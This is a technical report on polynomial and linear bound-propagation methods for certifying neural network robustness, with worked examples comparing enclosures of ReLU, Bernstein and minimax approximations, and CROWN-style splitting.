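# Polynomial Methods for Certifying the Robustness of Neural Networks

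## Robustness as a question about output bounds

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to an input, within a stated set of small changes, alters a neural network's answer. Such proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs (usually images) that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Attack programs search for these inputs heuristically and can miss some that exist (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*), so a failed attack does not prove that the network is robust. Most tools that do prove robustness bound the network's outputs with straight lines. Polynomial methods use polynomials of higher degree (the highest power that occurs) to approximate parts of the network, describe the sets of values that pass through it, or state the whole problem.

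### Networks, boxes and margins

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Write $y_0 = x$ for the input. Layer $i$ then computes

$$y_i = \mu(W_i\, y_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where the matrix $W_i$ holds the weights, the vector $b_i$ holds the biases, and the activation function $\mu$ acts on each entry separately. Each entry is a neuron. Three activation functions matter here:

- ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(0, x)$, which is zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged
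- the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1
- the hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh(x) = (e^x - e^{-x})/(e^x + e^{-x})$, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1

The last layer often has no activation function. In a classifier, it produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Without the activation function $\mu$, the layers would combine into a single linear map plus a constant, which is trivial to bound over a box, so all the difficulty comes from the activation functions.

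The perturbation set is the set of inputs over which the network's answer must stay the same. Usually it is a box of radius $\epsilon$ around a given input $x_0$, which contains every $x$ whose coordinates each lie within $\epsilon$ of the corresponding coordinate of $x_0$. For an image, each pixel may become lighter or darker by up to $\epsilon$, independently of the others. There are far too many such images to check one by one. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, note that allowing only two values per pixel gives $2^{784}$ images.

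The box is a modelling choice, and a certificate covers only the inputs inside it. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the example of a small white dot on an image of a digit. The dot changes a few pixels from black to white, the full range, so a box large enough to contain that image also contains the all-black and all-white images, which no network should classify as a digit.

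Now let $f_y(x)$ be the score of the correct class and $f_j(x)$ the score of a rival. The margin is the difference,

$$m_j(x) = f_y(x) - f_j(x),$$

and the network is robust on the box if every margin stays positive there. Proving this does not require the exact minimum of $m_j$. Any number $L$ that lies below the margin throughout the box will do, provided $L > 0$, because then $0 < L \le m_j(x)$ for every $x$ in the box. One such $L$ for each rival class is a complete certificate. If $L$ comes out at zero or below, the question stays open: the network may be vulnerable, or the bound may simply be loose. A single input in the box with a negative margin settles the matter the other way.

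### Soundness, completeness and hardness

A verification method is sound if its verdict "verified" is never wrong. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines completeness slightly differently, requiring the method to recognise every true property, but the two definitions are nearly equivalent in practice. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound, so sound methods are compared by how often and how fast they reach a positive bound.

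Computing the exact minimum is hard. Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that the underlying problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size, and few computer scientists expect one. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired gaps in their proof. The problem is to decide whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints produces an output that satisfies others. If the input constraints describe the allowed perturbations and the output constraint is that the rival scores at least as high, the network is robust against that rival when no such input exists.

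In their argument, the difficulty comes from the ReLU neurons. Once we fix whether each neuron's input is positive, the remaining conditions are all linear, and linear programming decides the case quickly. But $v$ neurons allow up to $2^v$ such patterns, so the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded. Restricting the architecture in other ways helps little, since Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard with a single layer and a single output.

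Verification can be hard even for networks with few inputs. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions on which it is linear. With $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers and at most $n$ neurons per layer, there are on the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ regions, and the brute-force method solves a linear program in each. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method is essentially the best possible in the worst case, so the exponent must depend on both the number of inputs and the depth. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems need exponential time. The paper also shows that approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network to within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, then, no polynomial-time method can bound the maximum to within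 a fixed ratio of its true value on every network.

These statements concern worst cases. Verifiers do settle many instances on trained networks, although Kaulen and colleagues report that challenging ones often remain infeasible within reasonable computing budgets. In practice, verifiers can instead solve a relaxation, an easier problem that allows all the real behaviours of the network and possibly others. Its bounds are valid but may be loose. According to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), convex relaxations are typically much faster than exact methods but give looser bounds.

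### Intervals and the loss of dependency

The simplest relaxation replaces every number in the network with an interval. The lower end of a weighted sum is computed from the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight; the upper end does the reverse. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease, so one applies them to both ends. For instance, if $x_1 \in [0,1]$ and $x_2 \in [2,3]$, then $2x_1 + x_2$ lies in $[2,5]$, and ReLU leaves that interval unchanged. Repeating this layer by layer yields an enclosure of the outputs, a set guaranteed to contain every value that can occur.

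This procedure, interval bound propagation, requires the least computation of the incomplete verifiers, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). Kaulen and colleagues observe that interval-based methods currently achieve the best results in certified training, where the training process rewards provable robustness. However, the resulting networks generally do much worse on unaltered data than conventionally trained ones. For a network already trained without certified training, the looseness of the interval bounds is a serious obstacle.

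A network with one input shows where it comes from. Let $x \in [-1,1]$ and let the two scores be

$$y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5.$$

The margin $y_1 - y_2$ is 0.5 for every $x$, so the network is robust. Interval arithmetic gives $y_1 \in [0,1]$ and $y_2 \in [-0.5, 0.5]$, and subtracting these yields $[0 - 0.5,\; 1 + 0.5] = [-0.5, 1.5]$. The lower end is negative, so these bounds do not certify robustness. A margin of −0.5 would require $y_1 = 0$ and $y_2 = 0.5$ at the same input, but the first needs $x \le 0$ and the second needs $x = 1$. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible case because it discards the dependency between the two scores, which vary together because they come from the same input.

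Linear bounds are enough to fix this example. Over $[-1,1]$, ReLU lies between the lines $0.5x$ and $0.5x + 0.5$, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = 0.25 + 0.5x + 0.25e$, where $e$ is an unknown error between −1 and 1. This is the zonotope relaxation that Albarghouthi works through. Both scores contain the same $x$ and the same $e$, so both terms cancel in the subtraction and the margin is exactly 0.5. Since linear bounds can also preserve the dependency between the scores, the advantage of polynomials must lie in the error term.

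### Undecided neurons and the case for curves

Suppose the input of a ReLU neuron lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$, the neuron outputs its input unchanged, and if $u \le 0$, it outputs zero. Both cases are linear, so a relaxation can represent them exactly. It has to approximate only when $l < 0 < u$, because the bounds then don't determine which case applies.

A larger $\epsilon$ makes more neurons undecided, and so do loose bounds on earlier layers. Loose bounds force a method to treat some neurons as undecided even though their inputs never change sign, and each of these neurons loosens the bounds further. With $v$ undecided neurons, an exact method that follows both cases at each one can end up with $2^v$ pieces. Linear methods instead enclose the kink in a triangle (the triangle relaxation) or another polygon, and split the problem into parts when that is too coarse. Sigmoid and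 tanh are not piecewise linear, so every neuron that uses them needs an approximation unless its input is constant.

In the worked example of Singh and colleagues, the network's inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ range over $[-1,1]$. The first hidden layer computes $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$, which both range over $[-2,2]$, so both of its neurons are undecided. A later neuron receives $s = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$. Interval bounds give $s \le 4$. The linear upper bound $\mathrm{ReLU}(h) \le 0.5h + 1$ gives the tighter result $s \le x_1 + 2 \le 3$, because $x_2$ cancels in the sum. The true maximum of $s$ is 2.

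DeepPoly, the tool that Singh and colleagues introduced, performs that linear calculation. The "Poly" refers to polyhedra, which are sets with flat faces, not to polynomials. DeepPoly attaches to each neuron one linear lower bound, one linear upper bound and an interval. Later verifiers have adopted this scheme. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses it for recurrent networks. This report classes all of these as linear methods.

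The common idea of the polynomial methods is to let a curve do the work of the line. In its most widespread form, one replaces each activation function by a polynomial, adds an interval (the remainder) that covers the error, and goes on calculating with the polynomial, in which the network's inputs survive as shared variables. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, give a quadratic for ReLU that on $[-2,2]$ works out as $(h+2)^2/8$. It never falls below ReLU and never exceeds it by more than 0.5. In the example just given it yields

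$$s \le \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x_1+2)^2 + x_2^2\right] \le 2.5,$$

which halves the remaining gap. The other end is less flattering. With its remainder the same quadratic gives $s \ge -0.75$, whereas plain intervals give the exact lower bound of 0. A higher degree is not automatically tighter, and it costs more, since the polynomials grow from layer to layer and finding their extreme values over a box becomes a problem in its own right.

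### Networks that steer something

So far the task has been to bound a network's outputs over a set of inputs. Kochdumper and colleagues call this open-loop verification and distinguish it from closed-loop verification, in which the network controls a physical system, such as a vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. The network's output changes the system's state, and the new state becomes the network's next input. A verifier has to enclose the reachable set, all the states the system can be in at a given time, over many control cycles. Any overestimate in one cycle enlarges the input set for the next. The shape of the enclosure also matters, because both the network and the physics can turn a box into a non-convex set that flat-sided sets fit badly.

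### Four approaches, four disputes

Linear bounds with splitting use straight lines, and tighten the bounds by dividing the input set, or a neuron's range, into parts and bounding each part separately. Polynomials carried through the network track the perturbation set layer by layer, like the quadratic above. Global polynomial optimization expresses the network and the property as one system of polynomial equations and inequalities, which is used to search for an algebraic proof that the margin cannot fall below some value. Networks built from polynomials have polynomial activation functions, so the activations don't need to be approximated.

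The approaches part on four points:

- Tightness for a given computing time: it is unclear how often a higher degree buys more than the same seconds spent on splitting.
- Scaling: a method that is excellent on a controller with a handful of inputs may be unusable on an image with hundreds.
- Feedback loops: the advantage of curved enclosures may be larger there than for a network alone, or may depend on the system under control.
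- Proof: the theorems concern real numbers while computers round, and *No Soundness in the Real World* exploits the gap between a full-precision model and its deployed version to mislead every sound verifier its authors knew of.

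## Replacing an activation function by a polynomial with a certified error

Suppose earlier bounds guarantee that the input $x$ of some neuron lies between $l$ and $u$. Most polynomial methods then take the same step. They choose a polynomial $g$ that resembles the activation function $\mu$ on $[l,u]$, and they compute two numbers such that

$$\underline{d} \;\le\; \mu(x) - g(x) \;\le\; \overline{d} \qquad \text{for every } x \in [l,u].$$

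The interval $[\underline{d}, \overline{d}]$ is the remainder.

Calculating with $g(x)$ plus the remainder is sound for any $g$, provided the remainder covers the error. A program may therefore pick $g$ by sampling or by rule of thumb, and only the remainder needs a proof. A badly chosen $g$ makes the remainder wide, so the resulting bounds are looser but still correct.

The remainder bounds the error only on $[l,u]$, so we also need to prove that the activation function's inputs stay in that range. In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) replace activation functions by polynomials so that a network can run on encrypted data, where only operations such as addition and multiplication are available. They plot polynomial fits to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, that are precise on $[-3,3]$ but diverge rapidly outside it.

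The running example is ReLU on $[-6,10]$. *BERN-NN* (Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues, 2022) uses this interval to introduce its tool, which bounds networks with Bernstein polynomials. The calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.

### Lines and quadratics for ReLU

If $l < 0 < u$, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of ReLU is the triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$. Three inequalities describe it: $y \ge 0$, $y \ge x$ and $y \le u(x-l)/(u-l)$. Because it has two lower sides, the triangle doesn't have the form "one polynomial plus a remainder". Zonotope methods keep the upper side and draw a parallel line below it through the origin. The result is a parallelogram, and it does have that form:

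$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \frac{u}{u-l}\,x + c + c\,e, \qquad c = \frac{-ul}{2(u-l)}, \quad e \in [-1,1].$$

On $[-6,10]$ the slope is 0.625 and the parallelogram is $2c = 3.75$ high at every $x$, so its area is $16 \times 3.75 = 60$. The triangle has half that area, $\tfrac12 \times 6 \times 10 = 30$.

For a quadratic, Kochdumper and colleagues impose three conditions: $g(l)=0$, $g'(l)=0$ and $g(u)=u$. The only quadratic that meets them is

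$$g(x) = \frac{u\,(x-l)^2}{(u-l)^2}.$$

Its remainder follows from school calculus. ReLU is linear on $[l,0]$ and on $[0,u]$, so the error $d(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - g(x)$ is a quadratic on each piece. A quadratic on an interval takes its extreme values at the ends or where its derivative vanishes, which leaves a handful of points to check. On $[-6,10]$ we have $g(x) = 10(x+6)^2/256$, and the points that matter are these:

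- At both ends of the interval the error is 0.
- At the kink, $d(0) = -360/256 \approx -1.406$.
- The derivative on the right-hand piece vanishes at $x = 6.8$, where $d = 6.8 - 6.4 = 0.4$.

The remainder is $[-1.406,\, 0.4]$, about 1.806 wide, and the enclosure has area 28.9. That is less than half the parallelogram's area, but only slightly less than the triangle's.

Kochdumper and colleagues point out that the formula works best when $|l|$ and $u$ are close. When they are not, the quadratic can be looser than a line. For $u > |l|$, the curve dips below ReLU by up to $(u+l)^2/(4u)$. On $[-1,9]$ that dip is about 1.78 and the remainder is about 1.87 wide, while the parallelogram is 0.9 high, so the quadratic is about twice as loose as a line on the same neuron.

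A least-squares fit is more general because it works for any activation function. Kochdumper and colleagues take ten evenly spaced samples in $[l,u]$ and compute the quadratic with the smallest average squared distance from the activation function at those points. This doesn't necessarily minimise the remainder, which depends on the worst error rather than the average. On $[-6,10]$ the fit still does well, with an error that ranges from about −0.94 to 0.50 and gives an area of 23.0.

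Taylor expansion, the textbook way to replace a function by a polynomial, is no use here. It builds $g$ from the derivatives of $\mu$ at one point, usually the midpoint of the range. ReLU has no derivative at zero, and everywhere else its derivatives describe only one of its two straight pieces. The midpoint of $[-6,10]$ is 2, and the expansion there is $g(x) = x$ at every degree above zero. The error reaches 6 at the left end, and the area is 96, larger than for any of the shapes above. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019), which presents a tool for analysing physical systems controlled by a neural network, gives this reliance on derivatives as one reason for using Bernstein polynomials instead.

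### Bernstein polynomials

The Bernstein polynomial of degree $n$ uses the values of $\mu$ at $n+1$ evenly spaced points. With $t = (x-l)/(u-l)$, which runs from 0 to 1,

$$B_n(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \mu\!\left(l + (u-l)\tfrac{k}{n}\right)\binom{n}{k}\, t^k (1-t)^{n-k}.$$

The factor after $\mu$ is the probability of $k$ heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $t$. So $B_n(x)$ is the average of $\mu$ over a random sample point whose mean is $x$. The formula uses no derivatives of $\mu$. Bernstein proved in 1912 that $B_n$ converges uniformly to any continuous $\mu$, meaning that the worst error over the interval goes to zero as $n$ grows. *Non-uniform non-asymptotical sharp estimate for the rate of convergence* (2015) recounts this result before refining the error estimate.

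The Bernstein polynomial $B_n$ of ReLU always lies on or above the function (Fatnassi and colleagues, Proposition 1). This is because ReLU is convex (it only ever bends upwards), and for a convex function the average of the values is at least the value at the average. *Shape preserving properties of generalized Bernstein operators on Extended Chebyshev spaces* (2008) calls this inequality familiar and credits Temple with the further result that $B_n$ never rises as the degree $n$ grows, so raising the degree never loosens the upper bound. Sigmoid and tanh bend upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right, so their Bernstein polynomials have no such guarantee on a range that includes zero.

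Proposition 2 of Fatnassi and colleagues supplies the lower bound: shift the same curve down by its value at zero. In symbols,

$$B_n(x) - B_n(0) \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; B_n(x).$$

This holds if the gap between $B_n$ and ReLU is largest at the kink. To the right of zero, their proof rules out a larger gap only on the grounds that ReLU is nonnegative there, which is not sufficient. The claim is still true, and it follows from convexity. The Bernstein polynomial of a convex function is convex, a fact that Abel and Raşa (2017) use in their proof in *A sharpening of a problem on Bernstein polynomials and convex functions*. ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so the gap is convex on each side. The gap is also nonnegative, and it is zero at $l$ and $u$, where the polynomial equals ReLU. A convex, nonnegative function that is zero at one end of an interval cannot decrease towards the other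 end, so on each side the gap is largest at the kink.

The remainder therefore has width $B_n(0)$, which takes one evaluation of the polynomial to compute. For degree 1 on $[-6,10]$, the curve is the upper line of the triangle and the enclosure is the parallelogram. For degree 2, the sample points are −6, 2 and 10, so $B_2 = 4t + 6t^2$. The kink is at $t = 3/8$, where $B_2 \approx 2.344$, so the enclosure has area $16 \times 2.344 = 37.5$. The area is 28.1 for degree 3 and 16.9 for degree 8.

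Bernstein polynomials have another attraction, which lies outside the single neuron: their coefficients bound them over a box at almost no cost.

### The best uniform approximation

Among polynomials of degree at most $n$, one has the smallest worst-case error on $[l,u]$, and it is called the best uniform, or minimax, approximation. It is the polynomial whose error reaches its maximum size at $n+2$ or more points, with alternating signs. The centre line of the parallelogram is the minimax approximation of degree 1 on $[-6,10]$, since its error is 1.875 at both ends and −1.875 at the kink.

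The Remez algorithm finds such polynomials for higher degrees. It starts from a guess at the $n+2$ points, solves for the polynomial whose error has equal size and alternating signs at those points, moves the points to where the new error peaks, and repeats. Kern and colleagues use it to fit the polynomials that replace the activation functions, and report that it is roughly twice as precise as standard Chebyshev interpolation, a near-optimal method that requires less computation.

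For ReLU and degree 2 one can solve the problem by hand. On $[-6,10]$ the answer is

$$g(x) = \frac{x^2}{20} + \frac{x}{2} + 0.625,$$

with errors of $+0.625$ at −5 and 5, and $-0.625$ at 0 and 10. The remainder is 1.25 wide and the area is 20. A Bernstein polynomial needs degree 7 to do better than this quadratic.

### Sigmoid and tanh

Kochdumper and colleagues approximate sigmoid and tanh by a second-degree Taylor expansion at the midpoint or by least squares, and find that least squares usually performs better. For tanh on $[-2,2]$, the Taylor expansion at zero is $g(x) = x$, which is off by 1.04 at each end, so the remainder has width 2.07. The standard zonotope line, whose slope is the smaller of the function's two end slopes, reduces the width to 1.65, and the best line, with slope 0.58, reduces it to 0.40. Because tanh is odd, the best quadratic on an interval centred at zero has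 no $x^2$ term and is the same as the best line, so only polynomials of degree 3 or higher can improve on it.

The error of these fits is no longer a polynomial, so checking a few critical points by formula doesn't work. Kochdumper and colleagues sample it instead, and cover the gaps between samples with a bound on its slope:

1. The slope of the activation function lies between 0 and $\overline{\mu}$, where $\overline{\mu}$ is 0.25 for the sigmoid and 1 for tanh.
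2. The slope of the quadratic $g$ lies between its values at $l$ and $u$. Call the smaller one $\underline{g}$ and the larger one $\overline{g}$.
3. The slope of the error therefore lies between $-\overline{g}$ and $\overline{\mu} - \underline{g}$. Let $S$ be the larger of these two in absolute value.
4. Sample the error at points no further apart than $\delta/S$. Between neighbouring samples it can change by at most $\delta$, so the largest sample plus $\delta$ is a valid upper bound, and the smallest sample minus $\delta$ is a valid lower one.

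They set $\delta = 0.001$. For the best line on $[-2,2]$, that comes to about 2,300 samples of tanh.

Huang and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole network, approximating it with a Bernstein polynomial. To bound the error, they split the input box into cells, compare the network with the polynomial at the centre of each cell, and add an allowance for variation within the cell. The allowance depends on a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. This method requires one approximation instead of hundreds, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of inputs.

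Kern and colleagues avoid repeated sampling by building a piecewise polynomial approximation once per activation function. For GELU, they use six pieces of degree 15 and straight lines at the outer ends, and check with interval arithmetic that the error is at most $10^{-10}$ everywhere. For each neuron, they then compare two polynomials, which again reduces the problem to finding critical points. They find these points from numerically computed eigenvalues, which they assume are correct, so the program falls slightly short of the theorem's guarantee.

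### Comparing the areas

The table lists the enclosures of ReLU on $[-6,10]$.

| Enclosure | Height | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0 to 3.75 | 30 |
| Parallelogram | 3.75 | 60 |
| Closed-form quadratic | 1.81 | 28.9 |
| Least-squares quadratic, ten samples | 1.44 | 23.0 |
| Best uniform quadratic | 1.25 | 20 |
| Bernstein, degree 2 | 2.34 | 37.5 |
| Bernstein, degree 3 | 1.76 | 28.1 |
| Bernstein, degree 8 | 1.06 | 16.9 |

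Fatnassi and colleagues print the same three Bernstein areas, but they give 80.0 for both the triangle and the zonotope. That number is the area between the upper line and zero, $\tfrac12 \times 16 \times 10 = 80$, which is not the area of either shape. The triangle also excludes everything below $y = x$, and the zonotope is a parallelogram with a sloping lower side. Even a relaxation with a single lower line can have an area of 48, if that line is $y = x$.

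The mistake changes the conclusion. The printed figures imply that a Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 encloses less than half the area of the triangle, but it actually encloses a quarter more than the triangle. At degree 8, the printed reduction in area is a factor of 4.7, but the correct factor is 1.8 relative to the triangle or 3.6 relative to the parallelogram. A higher degree therefore helps, but the gain over the triangle, the best linear shape, is modest.

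Most of the Bernstein enclosure's looseness is on its lower side. At degree 2, only 14 of its 37.5 units of area lie between the curve and ReLU, compared with 30 for the triangle. The other 23.5 come from reusing the curve, shifted down, as the lower bound. Pairing the curve with the triangle's two lower lines would remove them, but the enclosure would lose the convenient form "one polynomial plus a remainder".

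### How fast the error falls with the degree

When a function has a kink, the error of even its best polynomial approximation falls slowly as the degree grows. For $|x|$ on $[-1,1]$, the smallest possible error at degree $n$ behaves like $\beta/n$, where $\beta = 0.28016\ldots$ is Bernstein's constant (Stahl, *Best uniform rational approximation of $x^\alpha$ on $[0,1]$*). Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = (x + |x|)/2$, the best error for ReLU on $[-r,r]$ is about $0.14\,r/n$, so halving the error requires doubling the degree.

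Bernstein polynomials are slower still. Huang and colleagues quote a bound for functions with Lipschitz constant $L$ which, for one variable, reads $L(u-l)/(2\sqrt{n})$. The bound is loose (2.83 for ReLU on $[-6,10]$ at degree 8, against a true 1.06), but the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$ is correct for ReLU. The coin-toss picture shows why. At the kink, the random sample point has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{|l|u/n}$, and $B_n(0)$ is the average of its positive part. For large $n$ the distribution is close to normal, which gives

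$$B_n(0) \approx \sqrt{\frac{|l|\,u}{2\pi n}}.$$

On $[-6,10]$, approximating ReLU by its Bernstein polynomial of degree $n$ leaves a remainder of width about $3.09/\sqrt{n}$. Reducing that width to 0.1 requires a degree of about 950, while the best uniform approximation requires a degree of about 22.

Smooth activation functions behave differently. Kern and colleagues quote a bound of the form $4M\rho^{-n}/(\rho-1)$ for analytic functions, those whose Taylor series at each point of the interval converges to the function nearby. The constants $M$ and $\rho > 1$ don't depend on the degree, so each additional degree divides the bound by $\rho$. How large $\rho$ can be depends on how far the function extends smoothly into the complex plane. For the sigmoid the obstacles are poles at $\pm\pi i$. On $[-r,r]$ these allow any $\rho$ below

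$$\frac{\pi}{r} + \sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi^2}{r^2}},$$

which is about 6.4 for $r = 1$ but only 1.36 for $r = 10$. Much of the benefit of smoothness therefore disappears on wide ranges. Kern and colleagues observe the same for GELU, whose advantage over ReLU shrinks as the interval grows. The poles also explain a weakness of Taylor expansion. The series of the sigmoid at zero converges only for $|x| < \pi$, so on $[-5,5]$ raising the degree eventually makes the fit worse, while the best uniform approximation keeps improving.

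Bernstein polynomials can't exploit smoothness in this way. Voronovskaya's formula shows that their error at a point where the function has a nonzero second derivative shrinks only like $1/n$, where $n$ is the degree. *Iterated Bernstein polynomial approximations* (2009) contrasts this with the faster rates that other polynomials reach. The reasons to use Bernstein polynomials are their one-sided bound for ReLU and how little computation it takes to bound them afterwards.

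### From one neuron to a network

A tight fit at every neuron doesn't guarantee a tight bound on the output. Take the earlier example in which $s = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, with both neurons' inputs in $[-2,2]$. The closed-form quadratic has a remainder of width 0.5 and gave $s \le 2.5$. The best uniform quadratic, $h^2/4 + h/2 + 1/8$, has a remainder of half that width. Adding up its upper bounds gives

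$$s \le \tfrac12\left[(x_1+1)^2 + x_2^2\right] \le 2.5,$$

so the halved error gains nothing. The bound on $s$ is largest where one neuron receives 2 and the other receives 0. The closed-form curve is exact at 2 and too high by 0.5 at 0, whereas the best uniform curve, with its remainder added, is too high by 0.25 at both. Only the lower bound improves, from −0.75 to −0.5, and plain intervals still beat it with 0.

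Kochdumper and colleagues report a similar result from their experiments. For ReLU networks, the closed-form quadratic usually encloses the set of outputs more tightly than the least-squares fit, even though the latter has the narrower remainder on both $[-6,10]$ and $[-2,2]$. They also suggest computing several fits for each neuron and keeping the one with the smallest error. This is a sensible default, but it optimises each neuron separately, and their ReLU results suggest that smaller errors at individual neurons may not give a tighter enclosure of the network's outputs.

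The error bounds get looser with depth. The true error at a neuron is a fixed function of its input, but the remainder that replaces it can take any value in an interval, independently of everything else. Later layers multiply that interval by their weights. If a neuron receives 256 inputs with weights of size 0.1, and each input has an independent error of up to $\delta$, the errors can add up to $25.6\,\delta$. After three such layers, the factor is nearly 17,000 if nothing cancels. Wider bounds also enlarge the range $[l,u]$ of the next neuron, which then needs a wider remainder.

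Kern and colleagues replaced the ReLUs of a small CIFAR10 image classifier with best uniform approximations of degree 247. On the range $[-10,10]$, such a polynomial differs from ReLU by at most about 0.006. Accuracy hardly changed (67.57%, against 67.24% for the original network), but the proven bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs was 49.08, although the outputs on the dataset ranged only from −16.2 to 14.7. With GELU the proven bound was 0.93. These bounds cover every possible input rather than a small box around one image, so the approximation ranges are much wider than in a typical robustness query, and some of the 49.08 surely comes from looseness in the verifier. At degree 119 the ReLU bound was 102.47, so doubling the degree roughly halved the bound, consistent with the $1/n$ rate. At that rate, a bound of 1 would require a degree of about 12,000.

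## The case for linear bounds and splitting

Raising a polynomial's degree only slowly improves its fit to the kink in ReLU. A verifier can instead split the neuron's input range at zero, which leaves no approximation error because ReLU is linear on each side. The main rival to polynomial methods relies on such splitting. It keeps every bound linear, so that each takes very little time to compute, and uses the time saved to split. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the best tools in the field's annual competition seem to be converging on this design, run on GPUs.

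### Propagating lines backwards

The standard procedure is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018. It computes a linear function of the network's inputs that lies below the margin everywhere in the box. For a neuron whose input $h$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, it uses the two lines

$$\alpha h \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(h) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(h-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

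The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The slope $\alpha$ of the lower line is free. The calculation starts at the output:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Replace each output that has a positive weight by its lower line, and each that has a negative weight by its upper line.
2. Express the neurons' inputs through the outputs of the layer before, and collect terms.
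3. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, which gives $m(x) \ge w \cdot x + c$.
4. Minimise this over the box of radius $\epsilon$ around $x_0$. The answer is $w \cdot x_0 + c - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$.

Terms can cancel in step 2 because the verifier doesn't substitute numbers for the inputs until step 4. The lines require $l$ and $u$ for every neuron, so the verifier first runs the same procedure on each earlier layer. Nearly all of this is matrix multiplication, which a GPU can do for many neurons and many subproblems at once.

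Take the earlier example $s = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$, with $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$, $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$ and both inputs in $[-1,1]$. Suppose the margin is $2.25 - s$, whose true minimum is 0.25 because $s$ never exceeds 2. Both neurons have negative weights in the margin, so CROWN uses the upper line $0.5h + 1$ twice and gets $0.25 - x_1$, whose minimum is −0.75. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove that the network is robust, even though it is.

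Neurons with positive weights leave more room for improvement, because the line $\alpha x$ is a valid lower bound on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For the margin $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5x + 0.1$ on $[-1,1]$, setting $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 gives a bound of −0.4. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the two terms in $x$ cancel and the bound is 0.1, which is exact. Minimizing the area between the upper and lower lines would not single out this slope, because the area is linear in $\alpha$ and so is always smallest at 0 or 1 (on this interval every slope ties). The best slope depends on the rest of the network, so α-CROWN (Xu et al., 2020) adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent on the final bound. Stopping at any step still gives a sound bound.

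### Splitting neurons

No choice of slopes helps with the margin $2.25 - s$, because only the upper lines matter there. The verifier therefore picks an undecided neuron, say the first, and considers two subproblems:

- If $h_1 \le 0$, the first ReLU is zero. The bound is $1.25 - 0.5(x_1 - x_2) \ge 0.25$, which proves this case.
- If $h_1 \ge 0$, the first ReLU equals $h_1$. The bound is $1.25 - 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$, which still falls to −0.75, so the verifier also splits the second neuron. For $h_2 \ge 0$ the margin is $2.25 - 2x_1$, and for $h_2 \le 0$ it is $2.25 - x_1 - x_2$. Neither falls below 0.25.

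Five linear bounds, including the first attempt, were enough to prove the exact minimum. The closed-form quadratic bound, $s \le 2.5$, gives −0.25 for this margin.

Splitting can make the bound worse. Suppose the margin is $s + 0.1$. In the subproblem $h_1 \ge 0$, the margin is at least $x_1 + x_2 + 0.1$, which has a minimum of −1.9 over the box. Without the split, two lower lines of slope 0 would have given a bound of 0.1. The split gives a worse bound because the minimum lies at $x_1 = x_2 = -1$, where $h_1$ is negative and the subproblem doesn't apply.

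β-CROWN, due to Wang and colleagues in 2021, removes such inputs without leaving the backward calculation. In a subproblem where $h_j \ge 0$, subtracting $\beta h_j$ with $\beta \ge 0$ can only lower the expression, so the result is still a valid lower bound. If the condition is $h_j \le 0$, the verifier adds $\beta h_j$ instead. In the example, $\beta = 1$ turns $x_1 + x_2 + 0.1$ into 0.1. The $\beta$ values are multipliers of the kind used in constrained optimization, and the verifier tunes them by gradient ascent together with the slopes.

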